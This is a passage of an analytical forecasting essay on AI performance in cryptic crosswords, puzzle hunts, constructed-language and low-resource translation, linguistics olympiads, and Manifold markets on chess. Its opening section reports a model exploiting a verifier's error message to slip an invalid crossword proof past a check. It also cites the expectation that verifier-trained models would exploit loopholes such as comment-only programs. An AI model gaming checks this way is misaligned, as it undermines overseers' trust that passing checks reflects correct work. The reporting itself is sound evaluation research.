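A wrong answer should be harder to prove than a right one. For "rudeness about son's computer language (4)", the system's attempted proof of RUDE relied on RUD plus ASS spelling RUDE, and the verifier rejected it. The right answer is LISP, a programming language, formed by putting LIP (rudeness) around S (son).

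Andrews and Witteveen tested the system on 100 clues, each with the correct answer and one wrong answer of similar meaning. Depending on the model and the scoring method, the correct answer was easier to prove for 38% to 42% of the clues and the wrong one for 3% to 6%. The rest were draws. The verifier is therefore informative but weak, and it becomes less reliable as the list of candidates grows. If each of 19 wrong answers independently has a 5% chance of looking better than the right one, there is a 62% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95^19).

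Chatterjee examined the code of a later version that proposes 20 answers for each clue. On 200 clues, choosing the answer with the most successful proofs was right 14% of the time, while choosing the most frequent proposal was right 28% of the time. The full system uses proofs first and falls back on frequency. It did no better than frequency alone on those clues, but on another 200, adding proofs raised accuracy from 25.5% to 32.5%.

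In his own trial with a newer model, an error message from the verifier also helped the model get an invalid proof past one of the checks. The answer to "Soldiers occupy a position around river (4)" is EBRO, which is OR (for "other ranks") followed by BE, all reversed. The model instead tried to prove ERNE, another river. The error message mentioned that NE is short for north-east, and in its next attempt the model claimed to be abbreviating "North-East", words that aren't in the clue. That got past the first check, but another check stopped the proof. He tried only five pairs of clues and answers, and all five proofs failed, including those for answers he knew to be correct.

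Andrews and Witteveen had already listed loopholes of this kind. For example, a program containing only comments passes the verifier because it has no claim that could fail. They expected that a model trained to satisfy the verifier would almost certainly exploit such loopholes.

Human judges can resolve a forecast question about cryptic crosswords by comparing a model's explanations of the wordplay with those that enthusiasts post online for newspaper puzzles. If the model has to submit its answers and explanations on the morning a puzzle appears, it can't have read the solution in training. Few other language tasks offer both new material every day and answers that a reader can verify in a minute.

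### Old clues and unexplained answers

Newspapers have published cryptic crosswords for decades, so models may have seen old clues in training. Darmok doesn't seem to have benefited from this. Between May and October 2026, it solved 99.2% of 3,876 clues in 132 daily puzzles published after its models' training data ended. Chatterjee also compared Claude's scores on puzzles from before and after the end of its training data, and Claude did slightly better on the newer ones (83.9% against 78.5%). The newer puzzles may have been easier, since Gemini improved by a similar amount even though all the puzzles were new to it. Claude led Gemini by 9 points on the older puzzles and 8 on the newer ones, which suggests that memory helped Claude little, if at all. However, the newer group had only 87 clues, so the comparison could have missed a small effect.

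Scores that count only the final word also reward guessing. A model can guess an answer from its definition and length and earn as much credit as if it had fully understood the clue. When Chatterjee stopped asking for an explanation of the wordplay, Gemini ran out of time less often but was right on only 90.1% of the clues it answered, down from 98.5%. Having to explain an answer apparently makes the model guess less. A question that requires the wordplay as well as the answer would be a stricter test of the skill that people associate with cryptics.

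### What puzzle hunts add

In a puzzle hunt, a page may contain a grid, some pictures and a few odd sentences, but no instructions. Solvers have to notice what the parts have in common, work out what to do with them, and extract a word or phrase as the answer. Answers from several puzzles then feed into a metapuzzle, which also has no instructions. The MIT Mystery Hunt, one of the best-known hunts, takes place on the university's campus over a holiday weekend each January and includes live events and physical objects.

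A solver can confirm the answer to a cryptic clue at once, but may have no way to confirm progress on a hunt puzzle until the end. Scale Labs' *EnigmaEval*, a benchmark of 1,161 hunt puzzles from eight sources, classes a puzzle as hard if it takes five or more complex steps with almost no way to check them. A model that gets each step right 85% of the time would get all five right only 44% of the time.

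In October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led EnigmaEval with 39.3%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 37.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 36.8%. Each score has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so the order of the three is uncertain. Gemini 3.5 Flash was fourth with 25.4%. GPT-6 Astra wasn't among the top five. Given its crossword results, it seems more likely that Scale Labs hadn't tested it than that it did badly.

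These scores combine easy and hard puzzles. In mid-2026, leading models still scored near zero on the hard set, which includes puzzles from the Mystery Hunt, according to Epoch AI. Scale Labs also says that models fail entirely on the harder puzzles, but its leaderboard gives only the combined score, so the statement may date from an older generation of models.

EnigmaEval also leaves out puzzles that need audio, video or interaction, and most metapuzzles, so a real hunt would probably be harder. Contamination could raise the scores further, because the puzzles come from public archives and Scale Labs released the whole collection in July 2026.

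Newer models score much higher on a broader set of puzzles. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 23,777 riddles, ciphers, logic puzzles and other problems from the website Puzzling Stack Exchange. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 solved 74.8% of a sample of 255. These puzzles don't come from hunts and most presumably take fewer steps, so the gap between 39% and 75% doesn't measure progress between the two generations of models.

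Sharma and colleagues also give some idea of how a team of models might do, since 91% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the nine models they tested. The second-best model solved only one puzzle that GPT-6.1 had not. The strongest models tend to fail on the same puzzles, so a team gains little from having two of them. Weaker models added more, and a hunt team could benefit from their ideas because hunts usually let teams check an answer by submitting it. In a pilot with 100 illustrated puzzles, the two best models lost 24 and 35 points when they couldn't see the image.

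### The Mystery Hunt market

Manifold's market *Will a team consisting primarily of ML models complete MIT Mystery Hunt* lets traders bet on whether this will happen by 2030. Its creator, MoyaChen, has helped to write hunts. The market closes a week after the hunt weekend of January 2030. In October 2025, YES was at 25%, with Ṁ17k traded. That price predates Darmok's win and the release of GPT-6 Astra, so it is weak evidence of what traders would think now.

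The rules allow the team up to five human helpers, for typing in data and for physical tasks. The models must contribute at least 80% of the answers to non-trivial puzzles. They may search the internet and run other programs, which MP's chess market mostly forbids, but they have to decide to do so themselves. A human may switch on a camera or a microphone for a model, but may not look at a logic puzzle and send it to the model that is best at logic. The hunt must be new. If the organisers ban AI, the market resolves no.

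MoyaChen will accept confirmation of the win from MIT's administration, its Puzzle Club or traditional media, even if the organisers don't acknowledge it. MoyaChen has also promised to assemble a team if models seem close to succeeding by 2030, which reduces the doubt about whether anyone will try.

A trader called Marnix thinks five people can't complete the hunt however good their models are. Marnix had been on a team of about 15 people on campus and another 30 to 40 elsewhere, and considered it fairly small. Helpers have to sleep, MIT closes its buildings to the hunt at 1 a.m., and the campus wifi is poor, so a helper away from the team's room may lose the connection to the model. Large teams also win partly because they can work on many puzzles at once. Marnix also doubts that models will be good enough by 2030.

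A trader who disagrees expects models to become capable of directing a human team like puppets, and offered to bet on it at about 50%. Models can solve many puzzles in parallel, which answers the point about capacity for puzzles on a screen, but they can't be in six places on a campus. How much that matters depends on the share of physical puzzles, which MoyaChen expects to stay small because live events take organisers a lot of time and money.

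The dispute might still change the rules. MoyaChen suggested excluding puzzles that need more than five people from the 80% calculation, allowing more helpers if the model clearly directs everything, or lowering the threshold to 70%. If a trader thinks five helpers have an even chance of managing the physical tasks, a price of 25% implies a 50% chance that the models will be good enough. Allowing more helpers could then raise the price substantially without any change in the models.

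## Translating constructed languages and languages with almost no text

A translation has no built-in check like the wordplay that confirms a cryptic crossword answer. Models have also trained on huge amounts of translated text in languages like French, so a good result there may depend heavily on memory. Memory helps less with constructed (deliberately invented) languages and natural languages that have almost no written text, but few people can judge translations into them.

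### Why an invented language makes a test

Most constructed languages have few writers, so training data contains little text in them, but most have a written grammar, often by the inventor. In Lojban, a language based on formal logic, the rules of sentence structure are as explicit as those of a programming language, so a program called a parser can check whether a sentence obeys them. "Lo mlatu cu citka lo finpe" (the cat eats the fish) passes, but it would also pass with the cat and the fish swapped, so a parser can't detect a mistranslation that is grammatical.

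*ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collects sentences with English translations in 21 constructed languages. The table shows its counts for four well-known ones and adds Ithkuil, which isn't in the collection.

| Language | Purpose | Sentence pairs | Dictionary entries | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esperanto | International communication | 20,954,974 | 63,872 | Low, with European roots and a regular grammar |
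| Toki pona | Saying much with few words | 74,679 | 178 | Most words have many meanings |
| Lojban | Logical precision | 44,965 | 17,546 | Grammar unlike that of any natural language |
| Klingon | *Star Trek* | 40,167 | 1,427 | Invented words, and the object comes first |
| Ithkuil | Maximum precision in few words | – | – | One word can express a whole English clause |

Esperanto has plenty of text. According to *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), it has more than 380,000 Wikipedia articles and ranks 75th among languages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ithkuil, which John Quijada published in 2004, has very little text, and even Quijada doesn't speak it fluently.

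How easy a language is to translate depends on where its words come from as well as on how much text exists. Interlingua takes its vocabulary from natural languages, so anyone who knows some Spanish or Italian can guess that "Tote le esseres human nasce libere" means that all human beings are born free. In Kotava, whose inventor made up the words from scratch, the same sentence begins "Kot ayik sokoblir".

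Toki pona has only about 130 words, so its speakers describe most things by combining them. Jeong and colleagues give this translation of "My hovercraft is full of eels":

| kala | linja | mute | li | lon | tomo | tawa | telo | mi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fish | rope | many | (marks the predicate) | be in | house | moving | water | my |

The literal translation is "many rope fish are in my water-moving house." A reader who doesn't know the English original might well think the vehicle is an ordinary boat.

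### Recalling, applying and working out a language

Forecasts about translation often fail to distinguish three abilities. The simplest is recall, as when a model translates Esperanto because it has read a great deal of it. The second is applying a grammar, when the prompt contains a grammar book and a dictionary for a language the model has never seen. The third is inferring a language's rules from nothing but example sentences and their translations.

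Each ability needs a different test. Testing recall requires text the model hasn't seen, even if it knows the language. To test whether a model can apply a grammar, researchers have to check that the rules themselves helped, not just the example sentences in the grammar book. A test of working out a language is fair only if the model doesn't already know that language, which is hard to guarantee for any language that appears on the web.

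### How chrF scores a translation

Researchers usually score translations into rare languages by comparing them with a reference translation. The standard measure is chrF, which counts n-grams, or runs of n consecutive characters. Precision (P) is the share of n-grams in the model's translation that also occur in the reference. Recall (R), in this technical sense, is the share of n-grams in the reference that also occur in the model's translation. The score combines the two, averaged over runs of one to six characters:

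chrF = 100 × (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The variant chrF++ also counts single words and pairs of words, which makes it more sensitive to word order. With the usual setting β = 2, a translation with precision 0.6 and recall 0.4 scores 43, while one with precision 0.4 and recall 0.6 scores 55. Omissions therefore lower the score more than unnecessary additions do.

chrF++ does not measure meaning. If the reference is "the dog ate the fish" and the model writes "the fish ate the dog", all the words match, three of the four word pairs match, and the score is 78. A correct paraphrase such as "a hound has eaten the fish" would score much lower. Few systems reach 78 on any language in this section. chrF++ is useful for comparing systems on the same sentences, but no particular score means that a translation is good.

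### What models know of existing constructed languages

Jeong and colleagues asked 12 models to translate up to 1,000 test sentences per language to and from English, with reasoning switched off. They tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. On languages with borrowed vocabulary, the open-weight models averaged a chrF++ score of 35.2 into English and 21.3 from English. On languages with invented vocabulary, they averaged 14.5 and 9.2.

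These averages overstate the models' skill with borrowed vocabulary, because an English sentence copied unchanged already shares many letters with Interlingua. Jeong and colleagues therefore subtracted the score for plain copying. When the open models translated into the invented vocabularies, they scored 1.8 points below copying, so they would have done better by repeating the English. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash translated invented vocabularies into English, they gained 31.1 points over copying, nearly as much as the 33.8 they gained on borrowed ones. The two large models must have learned many of the invented words, since they couldn't have guessed them.

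The same difference appears in single sentences. Both large models correctly translated "A woman is reading" into Klingon as "laDtaH be'", literally "is-reading woman". None of the open models did, and several produced well-known Klingon expressions such as "nuqneH", a greeting.

Most models translate into English better than out of it, but the two large models did the opposite with toki pona, averaging 52.1 into toki pona and 34.5 into English. Toki pona has so few words that a model has a good chance of choosing the same ones as the reference translation. Translating into English is harder because a toki pona phrase can have several English equivalents. For example, a phrase that literally means "water-moving house" could be a boat or a hovercraft.

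All these scores mostly measure recall. The test sentences came from public websites and collections, so the large models may have seen some of them in training. Jeong and colleagues tried to estimate exposure by searching the training text of OLMo 2, an open model. For languages with borrowed vocabulary, higher scores were associated with more exposure (a correlation of 0.73 in one translation direction and 0.56 in the other). For invented vocabularies, exposure made little difference to that model's scores, perhaps because it had seen too little of any of them.

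Jeong and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model, separately on eight of the languages. The table shows its chrF++ scores before and after training on about a million tokens of each language pair.

| Language | From English, before | From English, after | Into English, before | Into English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esperanto | 49.5 | 54.3 | 60.5 | 63.0 |
| Toki pona | 13.3 | 59.6 | 23.2 | 41.1 |
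| Lojban | 9.0 | 43.5 | 19.0 | 46.3 |
| Klingon | 7.9 | 56.5 | 9.7 | 55.4 |

Training on all eight languages took about seven hours on a single graphics processor. Klingon scores hardly changed over the first 16,000 tokens, then rose steeply. Before training, the model translated the eel sentence into toki pona as "mi li pona e eels", roughly "I fix eels", which contains a grammatical error and an English word. After 262,144 tokens, it wrote "tomo tawa telo mi li jo e kala linja", which means "my water-moving house has a rope fish". The model had learned to describe things by combining simple words, as toki pona speakers do.

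A model may therefore be weak in a constructed language only because nobody has trained it on that language. A forecaster who extrapolates a slow rise from a score of 8 in Klingon could be wrong within a day if someone with a modest budget trains a model on Klingon.

Translation of natural languages with little text is improving too, without such special training. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, the average translation score on low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive model releases, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. These scores use a different scale from chrF++. The languages tested also have some text online, so recall probably explains part of the rise.

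### A grammar book in the prompt

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that more than half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar. Most of those languages have far too little text for ordinary training. A grammar book is much shorter than a training corpus and fits into a modern model's prompt, so *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) describes it as a plausible substitute.

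Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 with Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), a benchmark based on Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no written texts. The linguist Eline Visser had described Kalamang in a grammar of about 500 pages. In MTOB, a model receives the grammar, a word list and hundreds of translated sentences, and must then translate new ones. Tanzer and colleagues took the results as a sign that models can learn from a grammar book.

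The book contains two kinds of material, though. It explains rules, and it illustrates them with sentences like this one, which Aycock and colleagues reproduce:

| bal | se | sor=at | na | ma | se | nan=i | koyet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | already | fish (object) | consume | he | already | consume (linked to next verb) | finish |

The translation is "The dog ate the fish, after he ate." A model can learn from this example, without any explanation, that "bal" means dog and that the object comes before the verb.

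Aycock and colleagues separated the two kinds of material and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model that could process the whole book at once. The scores are chrF++, measured on 100 test sentences.

| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
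| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The examples take up less than a fifth of the book but account for nearly all of its benefit. The explanations seem to help a little with translation into Kalamang, where the score is 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples alone. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, because the explanations mention Kalamang words that don't occur in the examples. Across all their prompts, the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt predicted the score well, but prompt length did not. Vocabulary would also explain the 22.6 points from the explanations alone.

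They found the same with Nepali and Guarani, which the model already knew to some extent. Giving it a whole Guarani grammar even lowered its score for translating into Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2. A much smaller translation network, trained for an hour on the Kalamang book's example sentences, scored 34.2 for translating into Kalamang, almost as high as Gemini with the entire book.

Grammar did help Gemini somewhat in other tasks. When it had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from one with scrambled words, adding a short list of the language's features, such as word order, to the examples improved its results by up to 3 percentage points. So the model could apply a rule if the rule was short and the task depended on it.

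These results are strong evidence against the original reading of MTOB, but weak evidence about models in late 2026. Gemini 1.5 Flash didn't reason at length before it answered, and written reasoning helps with tasks like looking up a rule and applying it to a sentence. Developers can also train the skill directly. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to train models to draw on the dictionaries, grammars and examples in a prompt.

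Repeating the Kalamang test with a new model wouldn't be conclusive, because the grammar has been public since 2022 and the model may have read it. *SIEVE* (2026), which presents a training method tested on MTOB, omits sample questions to avoid leaking them into training data. A newly invented language would avoid the problem. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) explores how far models can help build constructed languages that resemble natural ones, which could provide a steady supply of new test languages.

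### Linguistics Olympiads

At the International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL), secondary-school students compete at working out languages from examples. Each contestant gets five problems, mostly about languages with very few speakers. A typical problem gives some sentences with translations and asks for translations of new ones, so contestants need no prior knowledge of the language, as *Linguini* (2024) explains.

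The 2024 benchmark LingOly contains 1,133 questions from 90 British linguistics olympiad puzzles. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) reports that LingOly's creators found that models outperformed people on several types of puzzle, but that multi-step reasoning remained a challenge "in absence of memorisation". GPT-4o, for example, could correctly translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh even after the experimenters had removed the information needed to solve the puzzle, because it had already learned Welsh in training.

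Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LingOly-TOO*, countered this by swapping letters and letter groups in 82 of the puzzles, so that the words no longer looked like the original language but the reasoning stayed the same. The swaps had to preserve the patterns that solvers rely on. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. Splitting up these pairs of vowels would make the pattern much harder, perhaps impossible, to find. Experts therefore wrote separate rules for each puzzle, and two former IOL medallists checked a sample to confirm that the puzzles were still solvable.

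The best models answered about 59% of the questions correctly with the original spelling. GPT-5 did best with the disguised spelling, answering 48% correctly overall, 81% at the easiest level and about 31% at the hardest. Four IOL medallists estimated that a sheet of problems takes 8 minutes at the easiest level and 75 at the hardest, according to *Think Fast* (2026).

Part of the drop could come from the strangeness of the disguised text rather than the loss of memorised knowledge. Khouja and colleagues tested this by giving 172 people either an original or a disguised puzzle. The disguise lowered people's performance by 5.7%, while the models' scores fell from 59% to 48%, a relative loss of almost a fifth. The comparison is rough because the human trial used only six fairly easy puzzles, but it suggests that the models had been relying on knowledge of the languages.

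Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% on the disguised puzzles when it reasoned at length and 30% when it didn't. This is another reason to doubt that the Kalamang results, which came from a model that answered directly, show the best that models can do.

GPT-5's 48% no longer shows how well the best models do. *The IOL-AI Challenge* tested 15 leading and open models on the 2026 IOL problems before they were published. Official jury members graded some of the answers by the rules used for human contestants, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned a score equivalent to a gold medal. In *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad*, yongzx (2025) tried OpenAI's strongest model at the time on the 2025 problems and concluded that it couldn't win gold. The problems and graders differed between the two years, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

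The gold medal is better evidence than any LingOly score that a model can work out a language from examples, because the problems were new and experts judged the solutions. But the result depends on computing power. The challenge also included a competition that limited each system to 30 minutes on one modest graphics processor. It drew 731 entries from 46 teams, and the two systems that went before the jury scored in the range of the bottom 5% of contestants.

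### Expert level without experts

An IOL gold medal is a clearly defined target because the contest has a jury and hundreds of former contestants, whereas "expert-level translation into Ithkuil" is not, because there are no fluent speakers to set the level or judge whether a model has reached it.

MTOB's human standard for Kalamang was a single person who had learned from the same materials as the models and wasn't fluent. Aycock and colleagues object that this person could have kept learning from the test sentences. Google later asked the same person to rate Gemini's translations alongside their own, which could have biased the ratings. Aycock and colleagues didn't use human ratings because they had no practical way to recruit proficient speakers.

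Researchers who are short of judges can have a model translate an English sentence into the constructed language and back, then compare the two English versions. Jeong and colleagues did this to check chrF++ and found that its scores on the round trips correlated at about 0.82 with those from BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare meanings. But a good round trip doesn't show that the intermediate translation was right, because a model that consistently used the wrong Klingon word for "woman" would still recover the original English.

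Forecasters can avoid some of this by choosing the judges when they write the question. For Esperanto, a panel of experienced translators could rate human and machine translations without knowing which was which. For Klingon, the panel would be small, and its members would probably know each other's style. For Ithkuil, the best judge might be Quijada with his own reference grammar, so the question would be whether a model can satisfy him. For Lojban, a parser could reject ungrammatical translations first, so the judges would only have to decide whether the meaning is right.

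### Two translation markets at 94% and 23%

Manifold's market *By 2028, can AI perform translation as good as a human* stood at 94% in April 2025. It compares AI with a human who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation, and it covers "most types of text" and "most popular languages", including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. Another Manifold market, on whether AI will by 2028 translate a text in a newly discovered language into English as well as a team of human experts, stood at 23% that month.

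Both milestones come from a survey of AI researchers, and much of the gap between them comes from how the questions were worded. According to Slator, a news site for the translation industry, the machine in the question about a newly discovered language had only one other document in both languages, "like a Rosetta stone". It would have to work out the language from that document, while for Chinese or Arabic it can draw on all the text it was trained on.

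The human competitor is also stronger. A team of expert linguists is about the best that people can offer, whereas plenty of bilinguals translate clumsily. Machine translation between languages such as English and Spanish is already often flawless, according to the University of Edinburgh. The university also warns of serious errors in many other language pairs, but most of those fall outside the 94% market's "popular languages".

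Someone must also find a new language, or stage a convincing substitute, and recruit a team to compete with the machine. If a trader thought there was a 40% chance of such a contest before the deadline, a price of 23% would imply a 58% chance that AI would win it. Traders may have this in mind, because another market on the same page, about whether AI would outperform traditional linguistics at translating the language of visiting aliens, stood at 70%. The aliens' language would be at least as unfamiliar, but that question assumes they visit, and its title sets no deadline.

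Both prices are from April 2025, long before Claude's gold medal. The medal should raise a forecaster's estimate of how good models are at the skill needed for the 23% market, since an IOL problem is like a small Rosetta stone. It is weaker evidence about translating a whole document, and Claude outscored school students, not a team of professionals. The medal changes little for the 94% market, because models' recall of well-documented languages was already good. The remaining doubt there is probably about how the market will count "most types of text" and whether "by 2028" includes 2028.

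Deciphering a lost language can be harder still, because there may be no translated document. Adkins (2026) writes in *Cracking the code* that every ancient language deciphered so far had either a bilingual text or a known relative. Linear A, the Minoan script from Crete, has neither. But Manifold's *Will Linear A (Minoan Script Language) be deciphered* put the chance of a decipherment by the end of 2029 at 30%, higher than the 23% for a new language with a Rosetta stone. The Linear A market has a later deadline, accepts a decipherment by people, and does not require a contest. Little has been traded on it, only Ṁ2.8k, and an older copy of the page, with Ṁ1,784 traded, showed a price of 49%.

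A search of Manifold found no market on AI and Ithkuil. The only market that turned up on a named constructed language was a bet on whether a human called Tetra would read a book in toki pona by the end of 2025.

Anyone writing such a market for AI would have to decide which ability to test. The experiment with Qwen3.5-9B shows that a question about Klingon would largely be a bet on whether a developer adds more Klingon to the training data. If the question instead specified a language invented after the model's release, with its grammar in the prompt and its inventor as the judge, the developer could not have trained the model on that language.

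## Turning market prices into dates and ratings

The markets on translation and puzzle hunts each provide only one or two prices, too few to show how traders respond to evidence. MP's super grandmaster market has been open since February 2023, so it has a price history. mr_mino's market has deadlines from 2026 to 2034, and their prices together give a rough timeline.

### The price of a super grandmaster's defeat

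The price history comes from saved copies of Manifold's page, but the date of a copy doesn't reliably show how old its price is. Two copies of the super grandmaster market, saved ten months apart, have the same comments and the same Ṁ740k traded. An October 2025 copy of Bayesian's duplicate market shows 55% but lacks his rulings of July and August, so that price must be older than the 62% on Manifold's copy with both rulings. The amount traded is a more reliable way to order the copies because it can only rise, and the comments on each copy show roughly when it was current.

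| Amount traded | Traders | Approximate date | Price of YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | April 2023 | 34% |
| Ṁ740k | 1,500 | Late 2024 | 61% and 63% |
| Ṁ800k | 1,500 | January 2025 | 67% |
| Ṁ1.1m | 1,800 | July 2025 | 53% |
| – | – | Autumn 2025 | 52% |
| Ṁ1.8m | 2,100 | Early 2026 | 43% |
| Ṁ1.9m | 2,100 | Early 2026 or later | 48% |
| Ṁ1.9m | 2,174 | About 10 June 2026 | 42.3% |

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) reported the 34% price and put the true chance lower. The latest price is 42.3%, from June 2026, and Accrue's *Markets by MP* lists almost the same figures for that month. The June price predates GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 4 models, so it doesn't reflect traders' views of them. The comments on the copies showing 43% and 48% differ only by one remark about the term "LLM", so the price can move five points without anyone posting a new argument about chess.

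### What traders cited on the way up and down

In late 2024, buyers of YES relied on DeepMind's chess network, which played far above club level without searching ahead. A trader called AdamK argued on Manifold that its training closely resembled a language model's and had needed only about 10 billion tokens. He expected developers to train on several hundred trillion tokens by 2026. If just 0.01% of 300 trillion tokens were chess, that would be 30 billion, about three times what the DeepMind network saw. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had also just come out, and he thought written reasoning would help most with problems that need search, such as chess.

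Another trader, sbares, instead thought the network showed the limits of playing without search, because it played about 1,000 rating points worse than a program that used similar computing power on search.

IsaacCarruthers agreed with AdamK that a developer could train a language model to play good chess, but doubted that anyone would find it interesting enough to do. He put the chance of that happening at about 30%. He gave 1% to a model's general reasoning becoming good enough, and 5–10% to a hybrid with a separate logic engine, though he thought a hybrid wouldn't count. Even with the hybrid included, these add up to at most 41%, while other traders on Manifold were offering to buy NO at 60% to 65%.

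The price peaked at 67% in January 2025, when AdamK called the market a countdown to the day a leading laboratory applied its reasoning training to chess. Reports of actual games were much less encouraging. One trader had easily beaten o1 pro in only his second game in years, and another said that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 stopped playing competently around move 13. A third, who held YES, wrote on Manifold that he would have to sell by late 2026 or 2027 if models still couldn't keep track of the board.

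By July the price had fallen to 53%. A trader called pietrokc pointed out that the best models still made illegal moves in the middlegame, nearly a year after the first reasoning models came out. Someone replied that performance on a task sometimes jumps from always failing to almost always succeeding when a new model comes out. That is a good reason not to put the chance near zero, but it doesn't help predict when such a jump will come in chess.

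Part of the decline was unrelated to how well models played. Several traders noticed only that summer that the grandmaster might have to play blindfold, which makes a suitable game less likely. Another comment on Manifold welcomed the arrival of people with more mana to push the price down. If those traders had been absent before, the earlier 67% partly reflected who was trading.

In the autumn, MP cited a leaderboard that rated GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 1200 and GPT-5 at about 1500, and concluded that general language models would not play superhuman chess until 2040. Another trader, Lilemont, replied that a model rated 2400 would already have a 4% chance of winning a game against a player rated 2700, and moved the date to 2037.

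DanielJohnston, a national master, thought the ratings were many hundreds of points too high. The leaderboard gave each model a starting rating based on the accuracy of its moves, as judged by Stockfish:

starting rating = 400 + 200 × (2^((accuracy − 30)/20) − 1)

An accuracy of 70% gives a rating of 1000, and the maximum of 90% gives 1800. He could find no evidence that this formula matched human ratings, and preferred the LLM Chess leaderboard, which uses an engine with a known rating. Another comment on Manifold noted a gap of 600 points between o1 and GPT-5 on that leaderboard, and estimated that at 600 points a year a model would reach super grandmaster level in 2028. That is about a decade earlier than the date from the other leaderboard, and the market price of 52% was compatible with considerable uncertainty about which to believe.

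Around the end of 2025, someone reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had played 20 games against Stockfish set to a strength of 1800, losing two by checkmate and apparently the rest through illegal moves. In early 2026, the trader who expected models to saturate Epoch AI's chess puzzles in late 2027 called the Manifold market, then at 43%, too optimistic.

Models had improved a great deal in the meantime, and the top rating on LLM Chess in May 2026 was about twice o3's. But the price in a market with a fixed deadline can fall while models improve, because less time remains. If traders in January 2025 expected the same chance of a win in each of the four remaining years, given no earlier win, a price of 67% implies an annual chance of 1 − 0.33^(1/4), or 24%. In June 2026, with 2.56 years left, the same annual chance gives a price of 1 − 0.758^2.56, or 51%. On this assumption, the passing of time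 accounts for 16 points of the market's 25-point fall.

The assumption is too simple, though, because almost everyone must have thought a 2028 model more likely to win than a 2025 one. If most of the original 67% reflected the chance of a win in the final two years, an uneventful 2025 should have lowered the price only slightly. In that case, most of the fall came from traders losing confidence that models would improve fast enough or that a suitable game would take place.

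### A timeline from mr_mino's prices

In mr_mino's market, traders can bet that any model announced before a given year will beat him. The prices are cumulative, because a win by a model announced in 2027 also counts for every later deadline. To find the chance for one year, given no earlier win, one divides the increase in price by the probability that was still left:

chance for the year = (later price − earlier price) / (1 − earlier price)

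On Manifold in April 2026, the price was 21% for models announced before 2027 and 46% for those announced before 2028. If no model announced before 2027 succeeds, the chance that one announced in 2027 will is therefore (0.46 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21), or 32%. The table also includes the prices mr_mino listed in 2025.

| Any model announced before | Price in 2025 | Chance for the added year | Price in April 2026 | Chance for the added year |
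|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20% | – | – | – |
| 2027 | 50% | 38% | 21% | – |
| 2028 | 69% | 38% | 46% | 32% |
| 2029 | 85% | 52% | 78% | 59% |
| 2030 | 91% | 40% | 79% | 5% |
| 2031 | – | – | 84% | 24% |

The 2025 prices imply a plausible timeline, with a chance of roughly 40% to 50% for each further year. In the April 2026 prices, the chance rises to 59% for models announced in 2028, falls to 5% for 2029 and rises again to 24% for 2030.

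The 5% seems hard to defend. If models still couldn't beat a player rated 1900 by the end of 2028, they might have reached a limit that another year wouldn't overcome, but then the chance should stay low in 2030 as well. It's also unclear why traders would expect such a sudden change at the end of 2028 in particular.

Thin trading is a better explanation. Only 131 people had traded across the market's 20 open options, and each option has to be traded separately to stay in line with the others. One large purchase could have raised the 2029 option, or traders could have failed to update the 2030 option after news. The 2030 option would have needed a price of about 88% to give 2029 a 45% chance, in line with the earlier pattern. An error of nine points in one price is enough to leave a year with almost no probability.

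Another pair of prices is inconsistent. The option "any open-weights model announced before 2030" stood at 80%, while "any model announced before 2030" stood at 79%. A win by an open-weights model would settle both options as YES, so the narrower option can't be more likely than the wider one.

A trader could in principle profit from this without knowing anything about chess. One YES share in the wider option cost Ṁ0.79 and one NO share in the narrower option cost Ṁ0.20, for a total of Ṁ0.99. The pair would pay Ṁ2 if only closed models won and Ṁ1 otherwise. But the guaranteed profit is only Ṁ0.01 per pair, and the trader might have to wait until after 2029 to collect it. Buying more than a few shares would also move the prices and remove that profit.

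The prices for individual companies are consistent with the price for any model only if the companies' results are closely linked. Google and Anthropic each stood at 73% for models announced before 2030. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one of them would win would be 93%, well above the 79% listed for any model. At the listed prices, each would win in about 92% of the cases in which anyone did. That is plausible if one general advance in training helps every laboratory. Prices of 51% to 56% for Meta, xAI and SSI may only mean that few people had bet on those options.

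The median date is less sensitive to these errors than the chance for a single year. In 2025, the price reached 50% for models announced by the end of 2026. In April 2026, a straight line between the prices of 46% and 78% put the median early in 2028, so traders had moved it about 13 or 14 months later. This delay resembles the fall in the super grandmaster market, although here the creator had committed to playing and no blindfold was involved.

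### Converting a price into a rating

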